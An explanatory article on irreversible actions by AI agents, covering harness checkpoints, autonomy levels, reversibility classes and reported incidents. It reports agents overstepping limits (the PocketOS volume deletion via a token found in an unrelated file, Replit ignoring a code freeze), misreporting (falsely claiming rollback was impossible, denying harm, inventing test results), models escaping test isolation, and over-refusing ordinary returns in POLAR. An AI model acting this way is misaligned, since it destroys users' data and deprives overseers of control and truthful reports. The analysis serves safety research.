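# Irreversible actions by AI agents between human checkpoints

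## Assistants, agents and the time between human checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The tools let an agent run commands on a computer, change a database, send messages or spend money, and it often takes many steps before a person looks at any of them. People can reverse many of these steps afterwards, but some are irreversible, and no later instruction will repair the damage if an agent takes one of those by mistake.

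Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emphasizes independence from the user, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. For irreversible actions the tools matter most, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

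### Wrong answers and wrong actions

An assistant, meaning a chatbot without tools, only returns text. Suppose a shop employee asks one how to delete old customer records, and it answers with a faulty database command. The employee may spot the fault, and no data is lost unless they run the command. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this kind of failure informational, because the user can discard the answer with nothing changed. It calls an agent's failure operational, because the agent has already changed something by the time anyone reads about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, makes the same distinction about harm. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

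The person who runs an assistant's commands was never a very good safeguard, since people do paste commands they have not read. But that person always has a chance to read a command before running it, and no one has that chance with an agent unless somebody has built in a checkpoint.

A misunderstanding that would only look silly in a chat can do damage when an agent acts on it before a human checks. A Microsoft AI Red Team catalogue of agent failures, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite, includes an agent that deletes an entire database table when the user asks it to "get rid of" one record.

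### An example: the old customer records

Suppose an online shop gives an agent access to its customer database, its payment system and its mail server. An employee types a request: clear out the customers who have not ordered anything for three years, and let them know. The job is an ordinary one. Of the 13 business workflow agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues found eight that act through connections to customer-management systems and update the records there. The shop's agent takes five steps:

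1. A query to the database lists every customer without an order in the past three years. It returns 412 names.
2. An edit to a settings file takes those customers out of a nightly import from the shop's old sales system, which would otherwise create their records again.
3. A refund pays out the store credit that nine of them still hold.
4. A deletion removes the 412 records.
5. An email tells the 412 people that the shop has closed their accounts.

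The same task could go wrong at the first step. Of the 412 customers, 38 might be active customers who pay by yearly subscription, which the shop records in a separate table that the query never checked. The query itself does no harm because it only reads data, but every later step relies on its list, and by the end 38 paying customers have lost their records and been notified of it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this general pattern: an agent makes an unverified assumption early on, later steps build on it, and the agent does not record what it did not know. The five steps also differ in how reversible they are, from the query, which changes nothing, to the email, which nobody can recall.

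### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic's documentation for its own programming agent, Claude Code, describes nearly the same cycle.

The harness, which is the program around the model, combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the employee's request into one long text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs (here, the database tool and the query). A tool call is a few lines in a format the harness can read, and it has no effect unless the harness's permission rules allow it. If they do, the harness runs the query, adds the 412 rows to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which uses it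 to produce the next call.

The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that point, and that its real output is usually the changes it made along the way. By the time an employee reads "I removed 412 inactive customers and notified them", the removals and notifications have already happened.

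A refusal by the harness does not end the loop. According to Anthropic, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An agent without permission to use the deletion tool might therefore try to delete the same records through a shell command. Developers can also cap the number of passes through the loop, or the money it may cost, but neither cap takes account of what a step does. The spending cap covers the fees for running the model and not what the agent pays to other people, so a mistaken refund would not count towards it.

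Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a language model becomes an agent only when surrounding software, the harness, supplies memory and tools. They cite a result from SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark, in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of the tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The harness also affects safety. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests that lacked the safeguards of its released products, OpenAI's models bypassed their isolation and compromised some of the company's own systems and those of third parties. OpenAI then built a new test for this behaviour and reported that the tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with a production harness and its standing instructions. The experiments were preliminary and concern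 one test, so they don't show how large the effect would be in other settings. Still, anyone assessing what a model will do with a customer database should also consider which harness it will run in.

Gertler and colleagues also distinguish guidance from enforcement. An instruction such as "never delete anything without asking" is text in the prompt, which the model may or may not follow. The harness applies permission rules to whatever the model produces.

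### Where a person can enter

A checkpoint is a point at which a person can see what the agent does and stop or redirect it. (Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code uses the word differently, for a saved copy of the user's files.) The bare loop has no checkpoint between the employee's request and the closing message, but harnesses add checkpoints in several places.

The earliest checkpoint comes before the agent changes anything. Claude Code has a plan mode in which, according to Anthropic, the model reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, while the harness in most configurations blocks edits until the user approves. The user can also send the plan back or rewrite it. In the shop, an employee who knows about the subscriptions could catch the error here if the plan includes the query's definition of an inactive customer, but a plan to "delete inactive customers" with no definition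 would look fine.

Later in the loop, the harness can use an approval gate, which holds a single tool call until a person approves it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The employee would then see the exact deletion command with its 412 customer numbers, which is more precise than the plan but much harder to judge.

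In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of its subscription plans would start in this mode from 14 August 2026, and newer versions of the program do so by default on every plan. The classifier may well stop a bad deletion, but it is not a human checkpoint, because no person sees the action. For users who had never chosen a setting, the change lengthened the time between human checkpoints while the model and the task stayed the same.

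Someone who is watching can also interrupt. Claude Code allows this at any moment, but some products don't. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that users of two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, could not intervene while a task ran. Four of the 30 products they studied ran on their own with no documented way to stop them. Even a good stop button only prevents the next call. If the deletion takes half a second, the customers' records will be gone by about the time the employee watching the screen notices.

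The remaining option is after-the-fact review, in which a person checks what the agent has already done. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the model edits files freely and the user reviews the changes later. This works for the settings file, because the employee can compare the old and new versions and restore a line, but it doesn't help with the email.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight does not mean approving every action "but being in a position to intervene when it matters". This seems right for the settings file. For the email, a person can intervene only before the tool call, and of the methods described here, only the plan and the approval gate reliably provide that chance. Both are also easy to give up. When Claude Code presents a finished plan, one option both approves it and switches to auto mode. An employee who chooses that option and returns for the closing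 message has let all five steps run between two checkpoints.

### Autonomy and the five roles of the user

The time between human checkpoints depends on the agent's autonomy, meaning how far it decides and acts without human direction in a given deployment. Autonomy is separate from capability, which is what the agent is able to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can change how much an agent involves its user while keeping the same model, tools and environment. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it works through sums in the background all day without supervision.

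Lassiter and Bent define autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, which makes it a capability. By that definition, the shop's agent is equally autonomous whether or not it has to ask before deleting, so the definition misses the difference that matters to the 38 subscribers. Capability and latitude also differ in practice. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that people gave its models less latitude than the models could handle.

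Scales for this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remote-controlled undersea work, and mentions the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, which defines each of its five levels by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the shop, with the same model and tools at every level.

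| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; calls on the agent for help | The employee decides on the steps, asks for a draft of the query, and approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent; can edit its work or take over at any time | The employee goes through the list of names while the agent drafts the email |
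| L3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks; requests changes instead of making them | The agent asks what should count as inactive, then does the work |
| L4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions, supplies passwords, resolves blockages | The agent presents the finished deletion for a yes or no |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs; can only switch the agent off | The employee finds all five steps in the log |

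The largest drop in protection for the 38 subscribers may come between L3 and L4, although a person still takes part in both. The employee is more likely to mention subscriptions if the agent asks "What should count as inactive?", as it might at L3, than if it asks "Delete these 412 records?", as it might at L4. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that writes a research report. At L3 it may ask what the user wants from the report, while at L4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm. They leave open how to keep users at L4 from approving without thought, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

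A lower level is not always safer. An employee who has never heard of the subscriptions adds nothing by approving the deletion, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that involving users can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. They also think L5 may be justifiable in a closed environment, where the agent's mistakes cannot affect the outside world, but a live customer database is not a closed environment.

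Commercial products already span several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, at L2 to L4. They place HubSpot's Breeze, a builder for business agents, at L1 to L3 while someone is setting up an agent and at L5 once a change in the data triggers the agent automatically. They warn that users may not anticipate which request will have real consequences when one chat window covers everything from answering questions to acting on the web.

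The levels can also vary within a single run. The shop could reasonably let its agent query the database without asking (L5) but require a person's approval for the deletion (L4). A single label for the whole agent would hide whether anyone has to check before it deletes the records and sends the emails.

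## What makes an action irreversible

An action is reversible if someone with the authority and the saved data can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if nobody can restore that state exactly but someone can largely make up for the effects, at a cost. Otherwise, it is irreversible. Which category an action falls into depends mostly on the circumstances rather than the command. For example, when an agent runs a command that deletes 412 customer records, the deletion is reversible if the company has a fresh backup and irreversible if it doesn't.

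### Three conditions for exact restoration

A backup alone does not make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, all of which must hold:

1. A version history, or a copy made beforehand, holds the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever does the restoring already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
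3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists every deleted value may meet the condition about records but not the other two. Suppose the shop's hosting company backs up the database every night, but only its own staff can load a backup. The employee has no authority to restore the data and must open a support ticket. Suppose also that one of the 38 subscribers tries to log in that morning, finds no account, and posts a complaint. An outsider has now seen the change, and restoring her record won't undo the complaint.

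### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes. A class describes what happens when a call succeeds as requested, so it does not cover tool malfunctions. If a call has several effects, the one hardest to recover from determines its class.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing; the call changes no outside state | Act | The query for inactive customers |
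| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state; all three conditions hold | Act, then notify | The edit to the settings file, if the old version survives |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance | The refund, if the shop is content to reinstate the credit and write off the payout |
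| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort; includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects | Ask every time | The deletion, if the hosting company must load the backup |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation | The email; also the deletion, if there is no backup |

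Two of the shop's steps could move to a different place in the table. The refund moves to R3 if the shop wants its money back, because nine customers would have to return it. The deletion could move to R1 if the harness copied the 412 records first, the agent had permission to write them back, and nobody outside noticed they were missing.

Waghmare and Sufi permit that last kind of reclassification only if the operator declares what the harness saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts, and the harness confirms the copy before the call runs. Their software checks the declaration and the confirmation, but it doesn't make the backup or prove that the backup works. That matters because in their experiments with files, databases, browsers and Git (a program that tracks versions of files), some standard undo commands did not restore everything.

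### Disclosure, and a disagreement about email

The shop's email is in class R4 even if the mail server lets the shop delete the stored message afterwards, because the recipients have read it and may have copied it or acted on it. Restoring the sender's data from a backup doesn't change what other people know. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let operators lower the class of other actions if they document a reason, but never the class of a disclosure.

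The boundary is blurry in practice because much ordinary software notifies people. An edit to a shared document, for example, may automatically message everyone who follows it. Waghmare and Sufi disregard the incidental notice and classify such an edit by whether someone can restore the document. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counts the notice will pick a higher class.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, would put the shop's email in a different place. They use four classes:

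- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, do not change the world.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file has in deleting it.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state. Their examples are a sent email, which the sender can correct, and a booked ticket, which the buyer can cancel for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

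The two schemes classify email differently because they are based on different kinds of email. An apology and a working account would repair most of the harm to the 38 subscribers who received a mistaken closure notice, so that email is compensable. If the agent had pasted the whole customer list into the message, no correction could undo the disclosure of 412 names. A rule based only on the tool has to cover the worse case. That is a good reason for R4, though it also means stopping many harmless messages.

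The four classes of Zhai and colleagues handle authority and outsiders less well than the other scheme does. They classify an action by whether an inverse exists, without considering whether the agent may run it or whether anyone saw the change in the meantime. Their formal definition of "idempotent" is also too loose. It requires that running an action twice has the same effect as running it once, so deleting the 412 records qualifies, because a second deletion changes nothing. Only their verbal definition, that the action leaves the world unchanged, matches R0.

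### One tool, several classes

The shop's agent may well use one database tool for both the query and the deletion, in which case the tool's name is almost no guide to the risk. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify individual calls. Each tool has a base class that reflects its broadest effect. Rules can lower the class when the call's arguments (the inputs the model supplies) match a narrow form that the rule's writer has identified as safer. The software assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise.

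Such rules have to recognise a safe form, not just check that alarming words are absent. A database command that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can still call a function that changes data. Earlier steps also matter, so once an agent has read data, an optional session guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out of the system, unless the operator has approved every destination.

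Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of these rules, and the software returned the expected class every time. But the expected classes came from the same rules. The checks therefore show that the program does what its designers declared, but they don't test whether the declarations are right.

### Reversibility and severity

If the agent charges a subscriber €900 instead of €9, the shop can fully refund the charge, which makes it compensable, but the refund may take several days and the subscriber's rent payment may fail in the meantime. A thank-you note to the same customer is irreversible but harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present their classes as an addition to judgments of severity and authorisation.

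A measure that ignores severity can also create bad incentives. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that receive a penalty when they can no longer return to an earlier state. The penalty is the same whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so once the agent has broken one, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

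### The irreversibility cost principle

People often change their instructions while an agent is working. Suppose the employee remembers the subscribers after the deletion and types, "Keep anyone who pays yearly." Zhai and colleagues ask what such a revision must cost, and answer with what they call the irreversibility cost principle. For each completed action that conflicts with the new instruction:

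- an idempotent action costs nothing, because there is nothing to undo;
- a reversible action costs whatever its inverse costs, which is typically little;
- a compensable action has a cost above zero that no algorithm can avoid;
- an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instruction in full.

They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". They argue that better planning, prompts or models cannot reduce the costs of compensable and irreversible actions, and that the only remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding ways to compensate or by restructuring the work so that irreversible steps come late.

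Each case in the proof follows directly from the definitions. A compensable action is defined as one that has no exact inverse and whose compensation has a cost, so undoing it has a cost. The proof is correct, and it establishes that a better model cannot lower the cost of undoing an action already taken. For example, no model can unsend the shop's email. But the shop also cares how often it incurs such costs, and a better model can help by not taking the action. It could check the table of yearly subscriptions, ask what "inactive" means, or hold the email until someone has looked at the list.

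The experiments by Zhai and colleagues support this narrower reading. They gave an agent running DeepSeek-V3 simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, and partway through sent a revision that contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken. Their proposed method, which resumes from just before the earliest conflicting action, scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Restarting from scratch scored 3.17 and discarded 11.41. An agent that had the same tools but knew the revision from the beginning scored 3.79 and had nothing to discard or compensate, so the information alone made the difference. A real agent can't know in advance that a user will change their mind, but the shop's agent could have found the 38 subscriptions in a table.

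Zhai and colleagues also derive a corollary that does not hold. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ratio) × n actions with unavoidable costs. This wrongly assumes that an agent's calls are distributed in the same proportions as its available tools. If an agent has ten tools, five of them irreversible, and spends 20 steps reading files, the formula predicts at least ten such actions, but the agent takes none.

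### A registry of 536 tools

An agent's harness has to classify a call before running it, and tools already carry some labels that can help. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which programs called servers offer tools to the agent. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The defaults are cautious, so a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool makes destructive changes and reaches outside systems. The hints can be false, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They are also fixed for each tool, whatever arguments a call passes.

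None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. A post on the MCP blog (2026) describes a possible "reversibleHint" that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently.

To see how much the hints miss, Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each a draft class. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These counts cover available tools and don't measure the share of real tool calls that are irreversible. They could translate the hints into a class for 481 of the tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's, with 85 higher and 33 lower. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison were among the mismatches, because no combination of hints translates to R2.

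Some differences would change which tools need a person's approval. If the harness requires approval from R2 upwards, using the hints would trigger prompts for 41 tools rated below R2 in the registry and skip prompts for 20 rated R2 or higher. Ten of those 20 are rated R4 in the registry but marked read-only in their hints.

The registry itself may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and the only completed review is weak evidence about its accuracy. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, rated 148 and left two open for lack of information. For 139 of the 148, Sufi approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The 148 ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a co-author approving an AI's suggestions is not an independent check.

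The review confirmed 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. It moved the other 30 up, 15 of them to R2. The extremes look fairly easy to recognise, but it seems harder to tell whether an agent can fully restore what it changed. Tools in R1 are supposed to meet that condition, and the scheme would let an agent use them to change things without asking.

### Do the classes save prompts?

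A simple harness could ask a person before every write and let every read through. Reversibility classes could improve on this by letting the harness skip the prompt for writes that are easy to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The runs came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo, which tests attacks on agents, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. For each rule, they counted the recorded calls that would have triggered an approval request.

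In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the class-based gate with its session guard would have produced 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 under the plain read/write rule. The session guard doesn't explain the lack of savings, because the count fell only to 1,891 when Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads. This suggests that nearly every write in these runs was in R2 or above. Simulating copies of private files before each eligible change saved only one prompt.

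The gate did better on attacks. In the other 949 runs, the data that the agent read contained planted instructions (prompt injection). Waghmare and Sufi could tie a successful attack to a particular action in 29 of these runs. The gate would have requested approval for all 29 actions, and the read/write rule for 18. The other 11 were web visits, which the gate treats as possible leaks because an agent can pass data to an outsider through the address it requests. This precaution is useful, but it concerns disclosure more than reversibility, and a read/write rule could adopt it too. The recordings also cannot show whether a person would have answered the approval prompts correctly.

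There might be real savings in a deployment where agents mostly edit files with a version history. But most of the benign runs are customer-service tasks involving bookings and orders, where few changes can be undone by restoring an earlier version.

### The idea in reinforcement learning

Well before language models had tools, researchers studied reversibility in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to do a task and, separately, to return to the starting position. Before each new action, the part of the agent that had learned to reset estimated its chance of resetting successfully. If the estimate was too low, it blocked the action and took control. In a small grid world, raising the minimum estimate required from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening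 the task.

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. If R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from s, the penalty is the average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0). Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage. If the baseline were the starting state, the agent would also be penalized for irreversible changes that other people make, so it would have a reason to stop a diner from eating sushi.

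Both methods need some way to tell which changes are reversible. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) found one that requires no labels. They trained a model to put shuffled pairs of events in chronological order. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass that falls and shatters. The intact glass always comes first, so the order is easy to predict and the change is probably irreversible. A rubber ball bounces back up, so the model can't predict whether its high or low position came first. The agent can then be penalized for irreversible actions or have them filtered out. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on robots that learn with little supervision, uses a similar classifier to decide when the agent should call a person.

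Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) object in *Learning to Undo* that the 2021 method depends on the agent's own past behaviour and can't undo a bad step. They estimate each action's chance of being reversed within a fixed number of steps, and add a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state. Their method reduced falls in a simple cliff-walking game by more than 99.8%. But the rollback relies on the game's ability to restore an earlier state, which a mail server can't do once a message is sent. Learning from experience is also harder outside simulation, because a shop can't let an agent delete customer records a few hundred times to learn whether they can be recovered.

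### POLAR: searching for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written knowledge instead of learned estimates. For each tool that changes something, a person records how another action could undo the change, how far to trust that record, and what the undo would lose. When the agent proposes a tool call, POLAR looks up the possible undo steps, checks them against the current state of the database, and tries to assemble a complete recovery sequence.

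Each step in the sequence gets a score. For an exact inverse, the score is the writer's confidence in the record, between 0 and 1. If the undo works only under some condition, the score is the same when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a compensation, the score is the confidence multiplied by one minus the loss. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system scores 0. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR refuses the call if that is below 0.80. For example, if the writer is 0.95 confident that rebooking compensates for a changed flight, at a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, so the agent may not change the flight.

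Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Average task reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task area. On airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest scored lower. Those two also lost more than 0.2 each on retail tasks.

Even the airline gains may owe little to the search for recovery sequences. Kang and colleagues tested a variant of POLAR that could use only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so it refused nearly every change. That variant gained 0.087 over its baseline, and the full version gained 0.080 in the same set of tests. Perhaps the weaker agents made so many wrong changes that refusing nearly all changes improved their results. POLAR never carries out the recovery sequences it finds, and task reward does not measure harm, so the results don't show that POLAR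 prevented harm.

The refusals may explain the poor results in retail. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 833 of them because of an effect outside the system. The retail tools it blocked most often were for returning and exchanging delivered goods, and customers ask for returns all the time. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, but they have no reliable results for it.

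Krakovna and colleagues described the same difficulty in 2018 with an agent that has to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the agent from breaking the eggs, which the task requires. Ferret estimates that about half the levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, require at least one irreversible move. Sending the shop's email was also an irreversible part of the task, because the employee asked the agent to let the customers know.

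## What agents have destroyed, and why

People sometimes learn how reversible a deletion is only when they try to undo it. In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. For most of a weekend, the founder, Jer Crane, did not know whether three months of data were permanently lost.

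### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its database on a volume, a kind of virtual disk, at the cloud hosting company Railway. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagree about some of the blame, but their accounts of the deletion fit together:

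1. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program uses like a password. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
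4. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. In fact it gave access to everything in the Railway account.
5. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, for the volume that held the live database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.
6. The backups that Crane could see in Railway's dashboard disappeared along with the volume.

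In both accounts, the agent changed nothing until the fifth step. A harness that requires human approval only for writes would have had one chance to stop it.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API too.

Crane complained that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that users could create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. Mein-MMO's *An AI deletes a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* quotes Crane admitting that PocketOS should not have had a production key on its computer.

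Early reports differ on the date. One, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. The database's own entry, *Incident 1469*, gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April, and the post describes a Friday afternoon, which fits 24 April.

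That Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some new customers no longer had a PocketOS account, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so anyone who relies on it alone will conclude that the data was lost. Railway also kept off-site disaster copies that customers could not load themselves, and it restored the database from its backups. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his message with the date 27 April, a Monday, perhaps because of time zones. Railway's chief executive said the restoration took 30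 minutes after he connected with Crane, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says it took two days. The two figures are compatible if Computing counted from the deletion.

The deletion therefore belongs in class R3 (hard to recover) of Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, not R4, although the restoration came too late to help the people who had queued for their cars on Saturday.

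### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this a confession, and several news reports quoted it at length.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a disaster can write a plausible account from the record in front of it, whether or not that account describes what produced the tool call. The agent accused itself of breaking a rule that forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, but it had sent a web request to Railway, which a literal reading of the rule does not cover. Crane says the rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, so the text of the rule is probably genuine. It is much less certain that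 the agent had this rule in view and ignored it.

Agents' accounts of their own actions are also unreliable in controlled tests. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models in them. Among runs that ended in harm, the agent left out or denied the harm in its closing message in 77 of 136 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The evidence about PocketOS's token and the missing delay is more reliable because the customer and the hosting company both describe them.

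### Three losses with other causes

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, when it deleted the live database of his company, SaaStr. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The agent was doing development work on the same database that the live site used, so the data's only protection was Lemkin's instructions, which the agent did not follow.

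The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly, a software blogger, writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered.

Anthropic's Claude Code took down the live system of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, by running `terraform destroy` on the wrong target. The command removes the cloud infrastructure listed in a state file, which is Terraform's record of the resources it manages. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the incident, the state file is old. The command is ordinary, and someone who saw only its name in an approval prompt could not tell which system it would remove.

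The third case involved OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent working through the inbox of a safety director at Meta, who had told it only to suggest deletions. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent lost that instruction when it compacted its context, shortening the accumulated conversation to save space. It then deleted more than 200 emails. A more obedient model would have helped Lemkin but might not have helped the director, because the instruction was no longer in its context.

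### 290 reports of damaged files

These cases became famous, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They found 205 on GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

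Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The impact figures come from the 207 reports in the first two groups, and each figure excludes reports that lack the relevant fact.

Bad writes were the most common kind of damage, at 44% of cases, followed by deletions at 39% and leaks of secrets at 17%. In the bad writes, agents replaced source code with placeholder text, for example, or cut files to zero length. A safeguard that checks only for deletions would miss the bad writes and the leaks. In 42% of cases, the damage went beyond the project the agent was working on and reached system files, personal files or secrets.

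Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial). Another 31% were easy to repair, often with Git, and 29% took the user substantial effort to repair. Git couldn't help with several of the partial losses because nobody had saved the lost work to it yet.

In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in the remaining 11% it made false claims, such as invented test results. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known, but by then the agent had already acted.

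Zhong and colleagues attribute 168 of the 290 reports at least partly to the model and 218 at least partly to the harness, for instance because a command filter or sandbox did not stop the harmful step. The causes overlap. Among the model's failures, they counted:

- 130 reports of a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user wanted to archive. In one, the agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads that character as the home directory.
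- 56 reports of instructions that the model did not follow. It ignored them in 38 reports and had lost them from its context in 28, as the OpenClaw agent did.
- 21 reports of prompt injection, in which the agent obeyed an attacker's text.

### What public reports leave out

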